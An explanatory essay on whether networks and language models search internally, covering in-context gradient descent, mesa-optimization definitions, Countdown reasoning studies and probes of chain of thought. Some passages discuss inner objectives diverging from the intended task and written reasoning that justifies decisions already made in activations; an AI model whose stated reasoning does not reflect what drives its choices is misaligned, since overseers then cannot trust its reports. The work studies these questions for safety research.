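In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the algorithm in pretrained models without assuming that it was gradient descent. They gave 12 language models sequences from 75 *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces visible symbols. The language models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm matched their predictions throughout. They proved that a transformer could run gradient descent on this task, but treated whether the models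 do so as a separate question. They also found that early layers contained information about candidate algorithms, which later layers bypassed.

There is a strong case that small linear networks perform gradient descent internally, and a reasonable case that transformers trained on synthetic sequences do. Whether language models do is unproven, but the small networks are enough to test the generate-and-evaluate definition.

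### Is an iterate a candidate?

An *iterate* is one of the successive points that gradient descent visits, such as the weights 0, 1 and 1.5. Each stands for an option, because the process could stop there and use it. But iterates do not clearly meet the other conditions for a candidate. Only one iterate is current at any time, so it has no competing option. Changing an early iterate changes all the later ones. Gradient descent does not need to score any of them, and the attention layers never compute a score.

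Gradient descent also doesn't select among its iterates. Each one replaces the last, whether or not it is better. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 5 and the error rises from 10 to 22.5. The following step takes the weight to −2.5 and the error to about 50.6, whereas a procedure that selected by score would have kept the weight at 0.

One reply is that the slope serves as a score. At $w = 0$, a slope of −10 means that raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.1, and lowering the weight by 0.01 raises the error by about as much. A hill climber would test both neighbours and move in the same direction as gradient descent. In a network with a billion weights, one gradient replaces a billion such tests. This is a good reason to regard gradient descent as a substitute for comparing neighbours that takes less computation, but it is reliable only near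 the current weights, as the jump to 5 shows.

Those who consider gradient descent inside a network a search can also cite "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which counts learning algorithms, chiefly gradient descent, as optimizers. Its definition doesn't require two options to exist at once. The generate-and-evaluate reading adds that requirement and so excludes the paper's own central example, which suggests that Hubinger and colleagues did not intend it.

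Some versions of gradient descent fit generate-and-evaluate without dispute because they use a *line search*, which tries several step sizes and keeps the best. With steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the candidate weights are 1, 2 and 5 and their errors are 2.5, 0 and 22.5, so the procedure keeps the weight of 2. An experimenter could look for a line search in a network by altering one candidate's stored error and checking whether the network takes a different step.

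Calling the iterates candidates in the attention layers also requires accepting candidates that exist only in an observer's description, as the weight $w$ does. Fu and colleagues had to reconstruct such weights by fitting them to a transformer's predictions. Iterative Newton fits the generate-and-evaluate definition even less well. Its successive values of $M$ depend only on the inputs, not the targets, so they can't be options that the squared error scores.

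### Whether the objective is really there

The 2019 definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a summary of the 2022 work, quotes two opposite reactions. The researcher davidad called the result strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are "real in practice". The writer nostalgebraist answered that calling such a network an optimizer is "vacuous", because it can't adapt to a different objective and because any program maximizes *some* function chosen to fit it.

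He distinguishes a program that can compute the slope of whatever function it receives from one that follows a single fixed rule, which happens to be the slope of squared error. The attention layer is only the second kind. If the objective were the sum of absolute errors, the slope at $w = 0$ would be −3 and the first prediction would be 0.9. The layer can't be switched to produce that prediction, although an engineer could build another layer with the absolute-error rule fixed in it.

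The charge of vacuity is slightly overstated. Unlike the sham objective, squared error can be stated without knowing the network's answer, and it explains what the layers do on new examples. But the charge does show that squared error is an explicit objective only in a weak sense.

A related dispute began with the claim that GPT-4 is not a mesa-optimizer because it has no fixed objective and pursues whatever the prompt asks for. A commenter replied that gradient descent has no fixed objective either. It minimizes whatever function a programmer supplies, so a definition that required a fixed objective would exclude it. The response was that "gradient descent" can mean either the general method or one run of it with a particular loss. The 2019 paper's contrast between the training objective and the trained model's objective makes sense only for a method paired with a specific objective.

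A program can meet both demands by having a place for an objective and keeping one particular objective there, as Stockfish does with its scoring function. The in-context learner also has a fixed objective, squared error, but it has no place where a different objective could go, and it takes only the examples from the prompt. A network that could switch among three kinds of error when prompted would fall between the two. The commenter who raised this case did not expect a sharp cutoff.

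### Networks that settle into an answer

Some designs have descent or something like it built in, and they differ in what they compute along the way. In a *Hopfield network*, which John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit is +1 or −1 and each pair of units has a connection weight $w_{ij}$. The network's energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$. Units update one at a time: each adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total. With symmetric connections, this never raises the energy.

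Suppose a network has three units in the state (1, 1, 1), with weights of −1 between units 1 and 2, 1 between units 1 and 3, and −1 between units 2 and 3. The energy is 1. Unit 2 receives −1 − 1 = −2, so it switches to −1 and the energy drops to −3. The network never computes either energy, but twice the size of the input, 4, equals the energy difference between the unit's two settings, so each update picks the lower-energy of two neighbouring states. This is closer to comparing options than a gradient step is, although the network doesn't score either state separately.

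A *deep equilibrium model* repeats one layer until its output $z$ stops changing, so that $z = f(z, x)$ for an input $x$. Gradient descent on the two examples has the same form, since each step replaces $w$ with $0.5w + 1$, which leaves 2 unchanged. But a deep equilibrium model's steps need not follow the slope of any energy. If a layer rotates a pair of numbers by a quarter turn and halves them, the pair spirals in to zero, and no energy has those steps as its downhill direction. Naming "distance from the final state" as the objective has the same problem as the sham objective, because measuring that distance requires the answer. The program around the model usually measures how far $f(z, x)$ is from $z$, which indicates whether the process has finished but not whether the answer is good.

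Energy-based models, by contrast, do compute a score. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes a design in which a transformer computes the energy of the current prediction at each step, and the program changes the prediction in the direction that lowers that energy.

| System | What it computes about quality | Does it compare options? |
|---|---|---|
| In-context gradient layers | The effect of the slope on each prediction | No |
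| Hopfield network | The energy difference between a unit's two settings | Two neighbouring states at a time |
| Deep equilibrium model | At most, distance from settling | No |
| Energy-based transformer | An energy for each prediction | Only if it keeps the best of several |

The energy is an evaluation function, but plain gradient descent uses only its gradient. If the program ran descent from several starting guesses and returned the result with the lowest energy, it would fully meet the generate-and-evaluate definition, though the search would be built by hand, as in TreeQN.

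### Three ways to draw the line

One response is to widen the definition to include any process that improves an answer step by step. The wider definition covers gradient descent, which restores agreement with the 2019 paper. It also covers Hopfield networks and perhaps most deep networks, since predictions tend to get better from layer to layer. But it excludes a network that finds the same least-squares answer in one calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer that does this, and it minimizes the inner loss better than any of their gradient-based networks. The wider definition is therefore a poor guide to which networks have objectives.

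The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search by degree, which avoids a sharp boundary. In-context gradient descent then ranks near the bottom of the scale because it visits one new point per step. But the number of points counted depends on how one treats a slope, and the essay's author and Wentworth disagreed about that. The definition also rates faster methods as less search-like because they visit fewer points, even when they reach a better answer.

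The remaining option is to define search narrowly, as one kind of optimization. Gradient descent, Iterative Newton and closed-form solutions would then count as optimization but not search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches, so this option departs from its terminology, but it fits the experiments better. Researchers test for search by looking for competing candidates and changing their scores, whereas they test for internal gradient descent by looking for errors that shrink from layer to layer and checking which loss accounts for the changes.

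The choice of definition matters for the worry about inner objectives. Under the wide definition, the two-example network is a mesa-optimizer whose objective is to fit some pairs of numbers. A commenter on the 2022 result made the same point with a network that minimizes $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which would only find a square root of 2. If search is a matter of degree, this network is a weak searcher, but a strong one with the same loss would be no more dangerous. Under the narrow definition, it doesn't search, but researchers still have to ask what it optimizes.

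Even a regression error can explain a network's behavior in a new situation. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on sequences, then gave them ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The first layer still paired every item with its neighbour, so it also paired $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$. The networks did worse than they could have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. Plain least squares on the same pairs produced the same rise. The networks' inner objective differed from the task people had set, which made their predictions inaccurate.

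The result could be more serious if the inner loss measured how far a plan's predicted outcome fell short of some goal. A network could then improve a single plan by gradient descent, without representing a rival plan. Researchers who looked only for competing candidates would miss this process, although the network would have the kind of objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

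## Search in written reasoning and search in a single forward pass

Candidates are much easier to find when a language model writes them down. Many current models produce *written reasoning* (also called chain of thought) before answering a hard question, and this text becomes part of their input as they continue. It often contains options, checks and changes of plan.

The 24 game is a convenient example. The player has to make 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Here is an invented piece of written reasoning for 4, 7, 8 and 8:

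1. "8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27. Too high."
2. "8 × 4 = 32, and 32 − 8 = 24. But that leaves out the 7."
3. "4 × 6 is 24. Can 7, 8 and 8 make 6? 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6. Yes."
4. "The answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4."

| Candidate | Evaluation | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 | Makes 27 | Rejected |
| 8 × 4 − 8 | Makes 24, but doesn't use the 7 | Rejected |
| (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 | Makes 24 and uses every number once | Chosen |

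These written expressions easily meet the conditions for a candidate. Each represents a possible answer, has alternatives, is checked and can be rejected, and an experimenter can edit one without changing the others. The objective is also explicit, because the prompt contains the rules of the game.

But most of the narrowing down doesn't appear in the text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,152 possible search paths for four numbers (24 ways to choose a pair of numbers and an operation, then 12, then 4). The model in the example wrote down three expressions. Once it had set the 4 aside, 7, 8 and 8 still allowed 48 paths, and the first one it wrote works. Whatever ruled out the others happened in the forward passes that produced the words.

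### Three places where a search can run

The commenter who called next-token prediction a kind of search also described a second kind, which runs across many tokens. Someone can ask a language model for ten options, have it rate them all by some standard, and tell it to pick the best. The commenter thought models could already do this reliably, and expected this kind of search, rather than search inside the network, to make very advanced AI possible. The post's writer agreed that this kind is much easier to identify, but said that without understanding the model's internals, it is hard to know how powerful the search will be.

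There are two ways to arrange a search across tokens. In one, a program outside the model runs the search. The simplest version, *best-of-n*, collects n answers from the model and keeps the one a checker rates highest. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a more elaborate version, the program calls the model to propose and rate steps, and does the backtracking itself, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes three next steps at each level and rates each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program drops the unpromising ones. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes two versions of the program. One keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each level, and the other follows a single path until its rating falls below a threshold.

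Here the network learned to propose and rate candidates through training, but a programmer wrote the loop that compares them. The search is therefore internal to the combined system but not to the network. Similarly, a Q-network doesn't perform the search internally when the surrounding program computes the argmax.

In the other arrangement, the model proposes, checks and abandons options in its own text. A program still runs the network for each token, but it only picks a token from the network's probabilities and adds it to the input. In another online discussion, one participant asked whether a long chain of thought isn't just a looping algorithm. The other agreed, but said this differs from running an optimization algorithm within one forward pass.

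Whether a search in written reasoning is "internal" depends on what counts as part of the system. The text is outside the network, but the model generates and scores the candidates itself, just as a person who solves a puzzle on paper does the searching. The Sokoban network also runs many times, keeping its activations between runs, and researchers treat its plans as internal. If the system includes both the model and the text it has written, a search in that text meets the 2019 definition's requirement.

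At each layer, a transformer's attention reads the activations stored at that same depth for earlier positions. A result from a late layer can therefore reach the early layers of a later pass only as text, through the chosen token, which carries about 16 bits. A written search has to pass its results through these tokens.

A search could also run entirely within the forward pass that produces one token. It would be internal and learned, but nobody could read it. Removing the external search program is one way to test how much a network can do alone. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero still plays very well without its tree search. The network might simulate moves internally or have very good heuristics.

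| Arrangement | Where the candidates are | Where the scores come from | Internal? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside program | In the program's memory | The model or a separate checker | Only to the combined system | The proposals and perhaps the scores, but not the loop |
| Search in text | In the text | The text or the activations | If the text is part of the system | Yes |
| One forward pass | In the activations, if there are any | The activations | Yes | Yes |

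The arrangements can also occur together, since every token in the first two comes from a forward pass.

### Learning to search in text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a language model to search without an outside program. The task was Countdown, a version of the 24 game with a varying target. They wrote 12 search programs, using breadth-first and depth-first search with two simple heuristics, ran them on 500,000 problems, and turned each run into text, including the dead ends. About 57% of the runs found a solution. They then trained one 250-million-parameter model on these texts and an identical model on only correct solutions to all 500,000 problems.

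On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of problems and the second only 25.73%, although the first had trained on just 285,000 correct solutions. The first model's states overlapped moderately with those of any one program, with scores from 0.27 to 0.57, which suggests it didn't just copy one of them. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the programs had failed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the programs could solve.

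This is good evidence that training can produce a search in text, even though Gandhi and colleagues supplied the format and the examples. It is weaker evidence about how the model evaluates its candidates, because the researchers deliberately left the heuristic scores out of the text. One sample run makes 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. It lists five first steps, then explores them in the order first, fifth, second, third, fourth, with no reason given. The numbers left after these steps add up to 90, 106, 106, 130 and 130, so the run starts with the totals closest to 18.

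A model trained on such texts has to choose the next state without a written score. It could compute a score for each state in its forward passes, or it could have learned which states usually come next. Either could explain its accuracy.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) found possible evidence that models evaluate states without writing the evaluation out. Its models learned to write a special marker when they should return to an earlier state. On Countdown, they did considerably better than models with ordinary training, even when they did no backtracking. The paper suggests that the marker works as an implicit assessment of the current state. This evidence is indirect, since the additional training could also have helped in other ways.

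Other projects mark more of the search's structure explicitly. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a six-number version of Countdown in which a marker shows when the search abandons a branch and which earlier state it restores. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, trained a model on complete search trees with markers for the branches. The model can expand several paths in one run, whereas an outside program would have to call the model separately for each path. Both formats make it easy to see which candidates the model drops, but the markers don't show why.

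### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can strengthen these habits without any search programs to imitate. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen's text already contained far more *backtracking*, in which the model gives up a failing approach, and *verification*, in which it compares a result with the target.

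Gandhi and colleagues then prepared Llama with examples of these behaviors written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama now improved as much as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples had wrong answers, but it stayed near its old level when the examples contained only filler of the same length. Llama therefore benefited from the pattern of proposing and checking, not just from correct answers or from writing more.

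Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It wrote out one combination after another, without any written evaluation, until it found the right one. Since the model stopped at the right combination, its forward passes must still have distinguished success from failure.

Writing out the whole search can be a disadvantage. Qin and colleagues trained small models on either the full text of depth-first searches or only the correct solutions. The models trained on searches then wrote one long search per problem. The models trained on solutions made many short attempts in parallel, and counted as successful if a checker found any attempt correct. With equal computation, the parallel attempts did better on Countdown, while the long search did better on Sudoku, where a solution takes many more steps.

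Qin and colleagues trained another model on Countdown searches from which they had removed one intermediate step. It did about as well as the parallel attempts, so it had apparently learned to take that step without writing it down. They measured only its performance, which doesn't show whether the model compares the possible results of the missing step or goes straight to a good one.

Reinforcement learning changed the two original kinds of model differently. The model that searched in text came to solve nearly 70% of Countdown problems, compared with 57% for the program whose searches it had imitated. The other model learned to solve more than 40% of new problems on its first attempt. Before this training, it could also solve these problems, but it often needed several of its 64 attempts. Afterwards, its attempts were so similar that making more of them helped little.

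The second change resembles DENDRAL's move from first principles to recipes. A search outside the model had found good answers among many attempts, and training made the model produce them immediately. The model may have stored better heuristics, or it may now do some of the comparing within its forward passes.

### How thorough the written search is

A model can write down many options and still search badly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if every step is legal, it reaches a solution, and every state it visits helps to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They use a simple formula to explain why easy tests can hide careless searching. Suppose a solution lies at the end of $d$ two-way decisions, $m$ of the possible endpoints are solutions, and at each decision the model explores both branches with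 probability $q$. Its chance of finding a solution is

$$p = 1 - \big(1 - q^{\,d-1}\big)^m$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 5. At a depth of 30 it succeeds 38% of the time, and at 50 only 6%. (The formula treats the solutions as independent, so it is too optimistic if many of them lie on the same branch.)

Lu and colleagues found that the reasoning models of early 2025 searched carelessly. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it answered 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). On the same numbers, QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times and used up its budget without answering. Six models were also asked to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six, including OpenAI's o3, eventually missed a growing share of the orderings as their number increased.

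Such a search still fits the generate-and-evaluate definition because Sonnet proposed combinations, compared each result with 24 and kept one that matched. A definition that also required the search to be systematic would exclude the searches many people do when they play the same game.

Newer models organize their reasoning differently. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) turned the reasoning of several frontier models on mathematics problems into trees, adding a new node whenever a model returned to an earlier stage. The shares of text devoted to planning, exploration and verification were similar across the models, but Astra had the most compact trees. Astra may need fewer candidates to find a solution, or it may discard more of them before writing anything.

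### Does the written search make the decision?

Suppose the model in the 24 example already had the solution, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, in its activations when it wrote "8 + 8 + 7 + 4". Its failed attempts would look like candidates, although none of them could have become its answer. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, by editing the text, or by *resampling*, which means running the model many times from the same point to see how its answers vary.

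In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the first method to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the reasoning. For comparison, they used another language model to judge from the text so far whether the model being studied had settled on an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and the early answers matched the final answer long before the reader could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved more nearly together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond; for GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Written reasoning therefore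 seems to matter more to the answer when the question is hard, though less clearly for GPT-OSS.

Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot at some point. This suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty. But the results were inconsistent on whether the backtracking or realization happens at the same step as the shift. A phrase like "this doesn't work" may therefore not mark when the model drops a candidate.

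In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after each sentence. They kept only cases where the reasoning clearly affected the answer. Usually a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. On average, this shift came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end. It often came after 13–23% of the text for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

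Before this sentence, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later abandoned it. Most of these temporary answers recurred across separate runs on the same mathematics problem. They look like candidates, but the evidence has the same weakness as the logit lens readings from Leela. Cutting the reasoning short shows only what the model would answer at that point. It doesn't show that two answers were present together, and a temporary answer might just be an unfinished calculation.

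Scalena and colleagues also edited the text by picking numbers at random and changing them by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence and cut the text after it, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they left that part alone and changed 20% of the later numbers, it kept its answer in 95% of cases. When they changed half of the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of cases, respectively.

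They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer, even when it contains doubts and rechecks. This understates what rechecks can do. Removing a check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, but the same check might have changed a wrong answer. Changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases, so that text had some influence.

An experimenter could test for search more directly by editing an evaluation, such as replacing "27. Too high" with "24. Correct", and letting the model continue. If the model then answers 8 + 8 + 7 + 4, its selection depends on the written score. If it rejects the expression anyway, its forward passes must evaluate the expression again. This test works like activation patching, but it changes the text, so it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

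Models sometimes make a decision before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. In some cases the probe predicted the decision correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one. In such cases, a reader could find options and arguments in the text and still be wrong about what settled the choice.

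### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models can reason without writing words. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's final vector at one step becomes the input to the next, so the model doesn't have to choose a token in between. This lets more information pass from the late layers of one pass to the early layers of the next. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* describes Coconut as an implicit breadth-first search that explores several next steps at once.

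Suppose a path from S can lead to A or B. In a written step, the model has to name one of them. But if the vector for A is (1, 0) and the vector for B is (0, 1), a single vector such as (0.6, 0.4) can hold both. The next pass can then build on both branches, and an experimenter could weaken one without weakening the other.

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 might be scores, or they might express uncertainty, like the animal classifier's probabilities. Meeting the generate-and-evaluate definition depends on whether a later pass lowers a branch's weight because of where that branch leads. If the weights never change for that reason, the vector only holds a set of reachable points, as in the transformers that merged such sets and compared nothing until the end.

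*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that continuous reasoning is better at exploring and written reasoning is better at carrying out exact steps. It measures exploration by how far the model's probabilities for the next step, $p$, are from a broad spread, $q$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If there are two possible steps and $q$ gives each 50%, a model that gives them 60% and 40% has a distance of 0.02. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has a distance of 1.61, and the distance grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

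The paper's result about written reasoning assumes that a successful chain puts nearly all its probability on one next step. The result also covers only a single chain, and a program can restore some exploration by sampling several chains. A low distance also doesn't show that a model searches, because a model with no information about which step to take would spread its probability just as evenly.

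Continuous reasoning also lacks the main advantage of text for this kind of research, which is that anyone can read a candidate and change it. Because the candidates are vectors, researchers again need probes to find them and activation patching to test them.

### What remains hidden behind each word

Writing lets a model take more serial steps than its fixed number of layers allows in one forward pass. In the 24 example, the model could write "8 ÷ 8 = 1" and use that 1 in the next calculation. It could also make as many attempts as its budget allowed. It could do both without comparing anything within a forward pass.

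A single forward pass might still involve search. When the model wrote "4 × 6 is 24", it could also have written "8 × 3 is 24", which leads to another solution because 7 + 4 − 8 = 3. The model may have represented both options in its activations and favored the first, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku represented two rhymes before it wrote a line. Or it may have learned that 4 × 6 is a good thing to try when there is a 4, which would produce the same written reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to look for "8 × 3" in the activations just before the model writes "4 × 6", and check whether changing its internal score changes which product the model writes.
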